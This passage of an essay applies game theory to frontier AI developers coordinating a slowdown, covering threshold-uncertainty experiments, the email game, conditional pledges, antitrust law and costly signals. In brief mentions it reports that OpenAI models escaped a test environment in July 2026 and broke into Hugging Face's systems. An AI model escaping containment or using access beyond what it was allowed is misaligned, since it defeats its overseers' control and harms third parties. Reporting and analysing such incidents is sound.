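Blume and Ortmann also ran a game in which earnings depended on the median choice, the middle of the nine, so one low number did no harm. Most players ended up choosing 7 in seven of the eight sessions with messages and in two of the eight without. The AI race resembles this game if catastrophe requires several reckless developers, and the harsher game if one is enough. A high p1 therefore gives each developer a better reason to hold when it trusts the rest, but it also makes the group depend on every member.

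### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In all of these games, the players knew exactly which choices led to the bad outcome. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) removed that knowledge. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, put them in groups of ten, and did not tell them that the game was about the climate.

Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. But if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a large sum. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and made a pledge for their own contribution, neither of which was binding.

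With a threshold of 150 chips and a loss of €15, an equal share is 15 chips and costs €6. If the others pay their shares, a player who secretly contributes nothing saves €6 but causes every player, including themselves, to lose €15. Each player therefore does best to pay their share if the others will, as in a stag hunt.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any value between 100 and 200. Within that range, each additional chip cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it, on top of the usual €0.05. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player won't contribute one, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, although the disaster would be just as bad as before.

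Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten groups in each of four conditions, also varying whether the players knew the size of the loss. When they did not know, the loss was between €10 and €20.

| | Threshold and loss known | Only the loss unknown | Only the threshold unknown | Both unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average proposed target (chips) | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
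| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average total contributed | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Players who gave less than they pledged | 2% | 2% | 82% | 75% |

Players who did not know the threshold promised slightly more than those who did, but gave about half as much. In 16 of their 20 groups, the total was too low to leave any chance of avoiding disaster. The other four groups faced at least an 80% chance of disaster, and each lost on the spin of a wheel. Pledges across the 20 groups were mostly attempts at persuasion. Only about a third of the players proposed the safe target of 200, apparently because the rest thought a lower figure would seem more credible and encourage others to give.

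Pledges were generally honest in the 20 groups (200 players) that knew the threshold. Two of these groups still failed, each because a single player gave far less than promised.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation. Many warnings about AI concern how terrible a catastrophe would be, but the experiment suggests that developers would find it easier to cooperate if they knew how far they could go before one happened. Nobody can yet name a level of capability at which control fails. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see the safe limit, which may be the model's most optimistic assumption.

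Groups may not need to know the exact threshold to cooperate. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that groups' behaviour was highly sensitive to how much uncertainty remained. Their theory predicts that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty is below a certain level and fail when it is above it. With the payoffs from Magdeburg, buying an expensive chip becomes worthwhile for selfish reasons once the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, instead of 100. Similarly, research on where AI capabilities become dangerous might not change developers' behaviour until it narrows the range enough to make restraint in each developer's own interest.

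Vague warnings also have some value. In the unknown-threshold game, many players gave their ten cheap chips, although a selfish player should have contributed nothing. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later study, reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. It adds that early signs of an approaching threshold might help. For AI, such signs would be measurements of how close a particular model was to a particular danger. Developers might respond to a vague warning as the students did, by taking cheap precautions and avoiding expensive ones.

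Barrett and Dannenberg think that countries have behaved like the unluckier groups in their experiments. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, governments recognised a limit of 2°C of warming and then offered cuts too small to meet it. The researchers recommend changing the payoffs rather than relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, changed the payoffs by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was each country's best choice as long as the others joined.

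### From students to AI companies

The finding most likely to hold for companies is that keeping a promise depends more on the game's payoffs than on how sincerely the promise was made. Students from the same pool nearly always kept a promise in one game and nearly always broke it in another, and a company with lawyers and shareholders has, if anything, more reason than a student to consider the payoffs. The damage that one defector can do should also carry over to companies, because it follows from the arithmetic of the game rather than from student psychology.

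We should not expect the same success rates among AI developers. A student who trusted the wrong person lost a little money and played again a minute later. In Blume and Ortmann's sessions, the full benefit of talking appeared only over repeated rounds. Developers may have only a few generations of models to learn whom to trust, and a catastrophe during any of them could end their chance to learn.

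Some differences favour the companies. They are fewer than the students in Magdeburg, they deal with the same rivals for years, and they can negotiate at length instead of sending a number or a single sentence. A student in Manchester who lied never met the victim again. Charness expects reputation to make coordination easier outside the laboratory. Reputation would help less near the end of a race, when the companies have few dealings left with each other.

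The experimenters also gave every player the same table of payoffs and enforced it. No one can do that for AI developers, who disagree about the danger and the prize. Each player learned soon after every round, at least from the payoffs, whether the others had cooperated. A developer whose rival had promised to slow down might wait a year for the rival's next model and still not know whether the rival had kept its promise.

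## Public statements and pledges that depend on others

Players in the laboratory games knew that their messages had arrived, but developers that negotiate through private calls and emails can be less sure. In theory, even a small doubt about whether a message got through can keep both sides racing.

### Why private confirmations can fall short

The standard demonstration is a puzzle from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Two players must coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. The version below follows the steps in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, using the two developers' payoffs.

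Developer A runs tests that show whether racing is fairly safe or dangerous, and the two results are equally likely. If racing is fairly safe, the developers are in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If it is dangerous, they are in the stag hunt, where a developer should hold only if it thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to hold. When the tests show danger, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email goes missing. Each email has a 1% chance of going missing. Each developer then sees how many emails it has received and chooses Race or Hold.

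If the tests show that racing is fairly safe, A races, because Race is dominant. The other cases follow from that one.

1. Suppose B has received nothing. Either racing is fairly safe, or A found danger and the first email went missing. The first explanation is about 99% likely, so B races.
2. Suppose A has found danger and emailed B, but has had no confirmation. Either A's email went missing (a 1% chance) or B's confirmation did (1% of the other 99%). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case B has received nothing and will race. A therefore can't put the chance that B will hold above 49.7%. It needs 53%, so it races.
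3. Suppose B has received A's email and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more. Probably the confirmation went missing, which leaves A in the position just described, and A will race. So B races too, even though both developers know about the danger.

The same reasoning applies however many emails arrive. On average, 99 get through before one is lost, and both developers still race. By then A knows about the danger, B knows that A knows, A knows that B knows this, and so on through dozens of layers. The developers still lack common knowledge, which requires infinitely many such layers.

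Oddly, the confirmations keep the developers from holding. If A could send one email and B could not reply, A would be 99% sure that B had received it, and both could hold. The result also depends on racing being the safer choice for a developer that can't guess what its rival will do. If the dangers were five percentage points higher, a developer would need to be only 33% sure that its rival would hold, so A could hold after its first email without waiting for an answer.

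Chief executives would not reason through a hundred emails this way. The argument assumes that each side is certain the other is a flawless reasoner, and it can fail if each allows for some chance that the other will trust a long and friendly exchange. Still, it suggests that more private calls may be a poor substitute for one announcement that everybody hears. *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists with more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. American labs that agreed at one meeting and Chinese labs that agreed at another would be in roughly that position.

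*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) finds that two players can coordinate without common knowledge if a mediator informs both in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. For example, if a mediator emailed both developers and each email had a 1% chance of going missing, a developer that received one would be 99% sure that its rival had too.

### What makes a message public

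Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) gives a more everyday example. Two colleagues are riding home at opposite ends of a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Both hear the invitation, and one sees the other look up, but can't tell whether the other saw them look up too. So they stay on the bus.

Chwe argues that public rituals exist partly to solve this problem. A ceremony conveys its message to its audience and lets each member see the others receiving it. This could explain why people at some ceremonies and council meetings sit in a circle facing inwards, where they can all check that the others are attentive. Chwe gives the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, as a commercial example. Most of its advertisements are for things people want more if others want them too, and advertisers will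 pay extra for an audience whose members know how large it is.

If five chief executives signed a pledge on the same stage, each would know that the others had signed and had seen everyone else sign. They could not learn this from five identical private letters. But if the five said publicly only that AI is dangerous, they would still have to guess who would slow down.

### Whether AI will have a fire alarm

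The best-known argument about common knowledge and AI is Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). It starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

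Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than unsure about the smoke. A fire alarm removes that fear, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Yudkowsky argues that AGI will have no such alarm because people will be able to dispute the signs until the end. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. AI researchers who think AGI is distant often cite the difficulty of their own work, but frontier work will always feel hard to the people doing it.

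Grace (2021) doubts that even fires have alarms of this kind. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace suspects that alarms mostly work by waking people up, or because someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. Concern about a danger usually builds more gradually, as when one person asks about a smell and another goes to look. Worries about the ozone layer and early genetic engineering both spread this way from a few scientists.

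Later events give each of them some support. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which looks like Grace's gradual build-up. But the signs of danger are still open to dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump responded to September's calls for a slowdown by describing the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax.

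Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance what will set one off and what everyone should do when they hear it. A person who has already said "if the alarm goes off, I'll go outside" can leave without seeming frightened. Developers could do the same by choosing their own trigger and agreeing beforehand how each would respond. The trigger might be a test result or the behaviour of the other developers.

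### A chain of five developers

Suppose there are five developers, and each will slow down once a certain number of the others have. The numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first developer slows down without waiting for anyone. The second sees this and follows, then the third, and soon all five have slowed. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used chains like this in 1978 to explain how riots start.)

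If the 0 becomes a 1, the numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all five developers keep racing because none will slow down first. The only difference between the two groups is that one developer now waits for one other to slow down, but an outsider might conclude that this group cares far less about safety. A warning could do a great deal of good here, because if it persuaded either of the developers with a 1 to slow down alone, the other four would follow.

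A conditional pledge can get all five developers to slow down without anyone going first. Each signs a promise to slow down if at least a certain number of other signers do. The pledge takes effect for everyone on the same day, once every signer's condition is met. When all five have signed, each has four fellow signers, which is enough for even the most demanding developer. Economists call such a binding pledge an *assurance contract*. Crowdfunding sites use a simple version, in which backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

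If the signers keep their word, signing carries almost no risk, because a developer has to slow down only if at least as many others sign as it asked for. If too few sign, nobody slows down. The pledge doesn't change the payoffs, so it suits a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would also need a penalty for signers that broke their word. Aumann's objection applies here too, since a developer that planned to race would still want to sign if that got its rivals to slow down.

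### How a conditional pledge can fail

One developer might refuse to sign and keep racing. Suppose the pledge releases any signer who doesn't have enough other signers, then checks the rest again. If five developers require 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 other signers, the number who stay bound depends on which developer refuses.

| Developer that refuses | Number that slow down |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The one that needs 4 others | 4 |
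| The one that needs 3 others | 3 |
| The one that needs 2 others | 2 |
| Either of the two that need 1 other | 0 |

In the last row, the four remaining developers have three fellow signers each. That isn't enough for the one that needs four, so it drops out. The others now have two each, so the one that needs three drops out, and this continues until the last developer is alone. A pledge loses more signers when a willing developer stays out than when the most reluctant one does. A willing developer might still stay out, for example because its lawyers forbid it to sign.

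A holdout may also be outside the group. Developers may care more about whether a particular rival slows down than about how many do. If all five insisted on including a sixth developer and it refused, the pledge would never take effect.

Developers may also hide their real conditions. A cautious company might say it would slow down only if all four others did, when one would be enough. If all five did this, the pledge would still work as long as everyone signed. But if the most reluctant developer refused, none would slow down, whereas the other four would have if they had stated their real conditions. A neutral organisation could collect the conditions in confidence and announce only whether they were compatible, which would make it less awkward for a company to admit how little it needs. This would not identify a developer that planned to race whatever the others did.

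Vague wording can cause the same collapse after the pledge has taken effect. Suppose one of the two most willing developers delays its releases but keeps training new models at full speed, believing this counts as slowing down. If the others disagree, the situation is in effect the one in the last row of the table. All five will end up racing again, and each may believe that another developer broke the agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes.

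### The employees' statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* is the largest public signal so far from people inside the companies. Its signers ask the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

The statement appeared on 28 July and had 1,224 signatures the next day, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more likely to sign, and the signatories included OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several of Anthropic's founders. Meta employees also signed, but Mowshowitz found Musk's company conspicuously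 missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

The signers' comments show that they could sign without agreeing on much. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement could start with only the United States and China.

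The wording made this breadth possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race, complained that "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security failures or to human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures. The trade-off is that a vague statement can make it common knowledge that many people are worried, but it gives little information about what any of them would do.

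John Schulman valued the statement for establishing common knowledge, and he also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. The statement probably helped with the problem Yudkowsky describes. A worried researcher at Google could now bring up slowing down at work and point out that OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly asked for the means to do it. That makes the subject less embarrassing and may make a real pledge easier to negotiate.

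But the signers commented in a personal capacity and did not commit anyone to anything. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says that many signers he had talked to did not want a pause. In terms of the five developers, the signers asked someone to draft a pledge, but none of them filled in a number.

### What the companies' leaders have said they would do

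A few leaders have come closer to naming a condition. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Amodei said there that a slower pace would be better for the world, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In June, Anthropic went further and wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did the same. Altman's remark in July, which Axios quotes from a podcast, had no condition about rivals.

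| Date (2026) | Speaker | What the speaker would do | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | Advocate a pause | Every company and country joins |
| January | Amodei | Prefer a slower pace | An enforceable agreement |
| June | Anthropic | "Expect" to slow down or pause | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same |
| July | Altman | Perhaps pace development | Society needs time to adapt to new capabilities |
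| July | OpenAI | Help to develop tools for pacing | The US government leads, with other labs taking part |

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the leaders who backed Amodei's call for pacing in September did so within hours.

Anthropic's statement comes closest to a conditional pledge, but it has most of the weaknesses described above. It uses the word "expect", which is weaker than "promise". The company did not list the developers it counts as near the frontier, so nobody can tell how many others would have to stop. Felstead reports that Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to check on one another. Hassabis's condition is clearer but much harder to meet, because a single country could block it.

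These conditions may already be compatible. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would each slow down provided that the other two did, they need only a way to make their promises take effect together. But each might privately require China's leading labs to slow down as well, in which case they are far from an agreement. Separate remarks at conferences and on podcasts aren't enough to determine which is true.

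OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for other developers. This shows that a leading developer can pause some training and survive, but not that it would slow down for the sake of coordination, since OpenAI was responding to a security problem.

### Finding an obvious place to stop

Developers that all want to slow down still have to agree on how much. Schelling observed that people often solve such problems by choosing the option that stands out, because each expects the others to notice it too. This option is called a *focal point*, or Schelling point. Without phones, the two friends in the department store might still both try the main entrance.

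*Schelling points in the AGI policy space*, a forum essay, argues that simple policies such as "Shut it all down" have a great advantage here because they are easy to repeat without distortion. If the policy is "Shut it all down if models show unprompted deception", everyone who passes it on can adjust the condition to suit themselves. A cap on the computing power used in training has a similar problem because there is no obvious reason to choose one number over another.

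This is a problem for pacing because developers can slow down by different amounts. A complete stop is a focal point, but few company leaders want one. The Magdeburg students who knew the threshold for disaster had an obvious target, an equal share of 15 chips each. Developers have no known threshold to divide. The July statement specifies the automation of AI research, which is more of a landmark than a computing limit would be. But Anthropic reported in June that Claude already wrote most of the code added to its codebase, so developers could easily disagree about whether they had reached that landmark.

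Focal points can also draw people to the wrong equilibrium. The essay's example is "We must beat China", a slogan that becomes more accurate as more people believe it. If American officials act on it, Chinese officials have more reason to treat AGI as a threat and to race in earnest. The essay expresses the hope that a rule allowing only one organisation in the world to work on AGI could spread in the same self-reinforcing way, with each country that joined putting more pressure on the rest. So far this is speculation, and the slogan has been spreading for much longer.

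### The antitrust limits on agreeing to slow down

Competing companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, including bare agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

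The legal risk depends on how the developers coordinate. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, higher if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, and highest if the developers sign a formal agreement with one another. The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would reassure a rival are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

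Even a public offer can lead to antitrust charges. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, with inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had told investors on a conference call how the company would price if the rival cooperated. An offer to slow down for safety if rivals do the same is more sympathetic, but it has much the same form.

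Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where a catastrophe would mostly harm people who were not party to any transaction. But a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages, so its lawyers may advise against taking the risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests that courts would treat companies more favourably if they funded safety research together but set their own timetables. Existing law partly protects such joint research. Under that arrangement, though, no company would have any assurance about how fast its rivals were moving.

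European law can be strict too. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to limit the development of technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The case shows that an agreement about technical progress can be illegal even if nobody fixes prices. AI developers would say that they were doing more for the public, whereas the carmakers had agreed to do less than they could have.

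The first American lawsuit came within a week of the September endorsements. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which made their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their complaint cites the July statement as an early sign of coordination. Whatever the merits of the case, making a statement public is useful to rivals but also makes it easy for plaintiffs to quote.

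Fear of such cases was discouraging cooperation before anyone sued. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason they don't collaborate more on security. The US government added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing its guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into replacing them, and they extended the deadline for public comment to 21 May (*DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

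AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt by the leading companies to keep out competitors. Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. He is surely right about precautions each company can take alone, but that doesn't settle whether the companies are allowed to agree on a common pace.

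Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. But many wanted clearer guidance, perhaps through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a proposed plan. Developers could use that procedure to ask about a specific conditional pledge before anyone had to slow down.

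A law could remove most of the problem. Felstead notes that if Congress required every frontier developer to stop when its models crossed specified capability thresholds, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Each American developer would also know that the same rule bound its American rivals, so it wouldn't have to rely on their promises. The law still wouldn't bind developers in other countries.

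## Signals that are costly to fake

Until governments impose such rules, a developer that intends to hold back has to convince its rivals on its own. A promise alone isn't enough, so the developer needs to do something that a racer would lose too much by copying.

### When a cost tells rivals something

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed that a signal is informative when it is worth its cost to honest senders but not to imitators. Suppose employers can't tell able applicants from less able ones, and pay graduates 100 more than everyone else. If a degree costs an able student 60 in money and effort and a less able student 120, only able students will take one. Employers can then identify able applicants by their degrees, even if the course teaches nothing useful. If a degree costs everyone 60, everyone takes one and employers learn nothing from it.

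*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) gives examples of signals from biology. A gazelle that sees a predator leaps high, which a slow gazelle would struggle to do. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have the same colours.

The political scientist James Fearon applied Spence's idea to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He explained that a leader can *sink costs*, by spending something now that can't be recovered later, or *tie hands*, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish the leader for breaking. Mobilising troops does both, because it costs money immediately and makes backing down embarrassing.

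A developer may not be able to reassure its rivals by sinking costs. Suppose one developer from the earlier model fears the danger and has the stag-hunt payoffs, while another is less worried and has the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. Everyone is racing, but either developer could benefit from persuading its rival to hold.

| | Worried developer | Less worried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff while both race | 18 | 36 |
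| What it does if its rival holds | holds | races |
| Payoff if its rival holds | 57 | 80 |
| Gain from persuading its rival | 39 | 44 |

If burning money would persuade the rival, the worried developer would burn up to 39 and the less worried one up to 44. The less worried developer would match any sum the worried one would burn, so the rival would learn nothing. Burning between 39 and 44 would backfire, because only the developer that planned to race would burn that much.

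*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds the same problem between countries. Patell and Guest imagine that the United States is about to get powerful AI first and wants to assure its adversaries that it won't use the AI to destroy them. An aggressive American government would gain more from being believed than a restrained one, because it could dominate its adversaries once they let down their guard. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept.

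Like the fine in the earlier example, a penalty for racing after a pledge makes the less worried developer hold if it exceeds 23, the difference between 80 and 57. Both developers would then pledge and hold, so the penalty doesn't reveal which one is worried, but the rival no longer needs to know.

These figures depend on the less worried developer's beliefs. A developer that thought racing added no danger would gain 38 by persuading its rival to hold, slightly less than the worried developer's 39. In principle, burning 38.5 would distinguish the two, but nobody could set the amount that precisely. The penalty for breaking a pledge would also have to exceed 38 to stop the developer that saw no added danger from racing.

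The penalty for breaking a pledge should lapse if the rival races. Otherwise, a less worried developer that had pledged would keep holding even while its rival raced, because holding would give it 16 and racing only 12 after the penalty of 24. This is another reason to make a pledge conditional.

### Penalties that survive victory

A bigger prize requires a bigger penalty. If a sole winner got 200 instead of 100, the less worried developer would expect 160 from racing alone, and only a penalty above 103 would stop it. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could make today's large sums look trivial. Its owner might also stop caring about reputation and be too powerful for anyone to punish. They add that intentions can change as power gets closer, so a leader's sincere promise may not stay sincere.

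A deposit avoids part of this problem because nobody has to collect from the winner. A developer could give a large sum to a neutral party and get it back only if it held back. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) calls this a *reducible* cost, because the sender pays up front but can recover some of it by keeping its word. Quek also describes *installment costs*, which fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low.

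That result is encouraging for deposits, but Quek studied threats, which are easier to make believable than reassurances. A deposit might also convince onlookers even if it is too small to change what the developer does.

### Building trust with a slowdown of the right size

Slowing down is also a signal. It can work where burning money fails because a developer that wants to race loses more by slowing down than one that wants to hold back. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that rivals can reassure each other if trustworthy rivals are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve cooperation.

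In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each player has either stag-hunt or prisoner's-dilemma preferences and knows only its own. Both players choose in the first round, see what the other did, and then choose again. The stakes can differ between rounds.

Suppose the rounds are two generations of AI models, and each developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that its rival is worried. The table uses the two developers' payoffs to show each one's expected gain for first rounds of different sizes, compared with everyone racing in both rounds. It assumes that only worried rivals hold in the first round and that they then trust anyone who also held.

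| Importance of the first model relative to the second | Worried developer: hold or race | Less worried developer: hold or race | Who holds in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 or 0.3 | 2.8 or 0.4 | Both |
| 40% | 2.6 or 1.3 | −2.0 or 1.8 | Only the worried developer |
| 100% | 0.6 or 3.2 | −11.5 or 4.4 | Neither |

When the early stakes are about 22% to 60% of the later stakes, only a worried developer holds back, so its rival can safely believe that it is worried. If the early stakes are lower, a less worried developer also holds back so that it can exploit a trusting rival later. If they are higher, even a worried developer won't take the risk.

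Kydd claims that this middle range always exists, however little the players trust each other. The less they trust each other, the smaller the first step should be, because a deceiver is then less likely to find somebody to exploit. If each developer thought its rival had a one in three chance of being worried, the first model would have to be at least 70% as important as the second. Developers don't know how important a model will be before they train it, so they could easily choose a step of the wrong size.

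Yoder and Haynes note that Acharya and Ramsay's model of two fearful countries allows only talk that costs nothing, so its pessimistic result doesn't rule this out.

People are harder to reassure than Kydd's theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, play the two-round game for money. As predicted, pairs of well-meaning players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. Well-meaning players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round mattered least, and nearly 85% when it mattered most. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being well-meaning, 60% to 80% of well-meaning pairs still ended in conflict, even at moderate stakes.

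*Price of Peace* (2020) tested how Americans responded to costly signals over the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and found that those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. A developer's pause might similarly impress the rivals that already trusted it and leave the others as suspicious as before.

### Steps that one developer can take

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands) and expensive testing facilities (sunk costs). Rosenstock lists a wider range of ways for developers to signal good intentions, from ethics principles and press releases to independent audits. The table covers the steps most relevant to a race.

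| Step | Who bears the cost | What rivals can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Published commitment with a penalty | The developer, if it breaks its word | The promise, but not always a breach |
| Giving outsiders power to stop a project | Founders and investors, who lose control | The legal documents, but not how freely the outsiders can act |
| Delaying a release | The developer, which loses sales, and customers, who wait | That nothing has appeared, but not why |
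| Spending on safety | The developer, or its customers if prices rise | Mostly what the developer reports |
| Sharing safety research | The developer, which gives away staff time and perhaps an advantage | The research itself |

Sharing safety research is the easiest step to observe but a weak sign of restraint. A developer that plans to race still benefits if its rivals' systems are less likely to cause a catastrophe, so it may share its research too. Sharing would be a stronger sign if it also gave away methods that made rivals faster, but that would speed up the race.

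Spending on safety has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a lot, but a company whose models have broken into another company's systems has selfish reasons to watch them. Rosenstock also warns that a measure loses its meaning once people reward it. If governments or customers favoured developers that spent 20% of their computing power on safety, developers would have a reason to relabel other work as safety.

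A change in governance can constrain a company more than a promise can, provided the new arrangement holds under pressure. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Staff and investors revolted, and Altman returned within days. Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, was one of the board members who left.

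CSET's example of a well-chosen signal is Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic had an early version in 2022 but held it back until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic probably lost a good deal by waiting, since ChatGPT became famous instead. But rivals could not see the delay while it was happening, so it could not have reassured them when they were deciding how fast to go.

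According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a broad release. The description made clear that Anthropic had a finished model to withhold, but it also showed rivals how far ahead the company was. Withholding a finished model also doesn't show that a company has slowed its work on the next one.

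### Two promises about racing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If rivals believed the promise, it could slow a race considerably. A leader that did not fear being overtaken by OpenAI could spend more time on safety, and there would be one fewer racer. But OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are to AGI, and the charter sets no penalty for deciding in its own favour. A company could publish the clause and never stop racing without clearly breaking it. OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets the condition, although several rivals, including Anthropic, say that safety is their priority.

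The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it does not commit OpenAI to slowing down if it is about to win.

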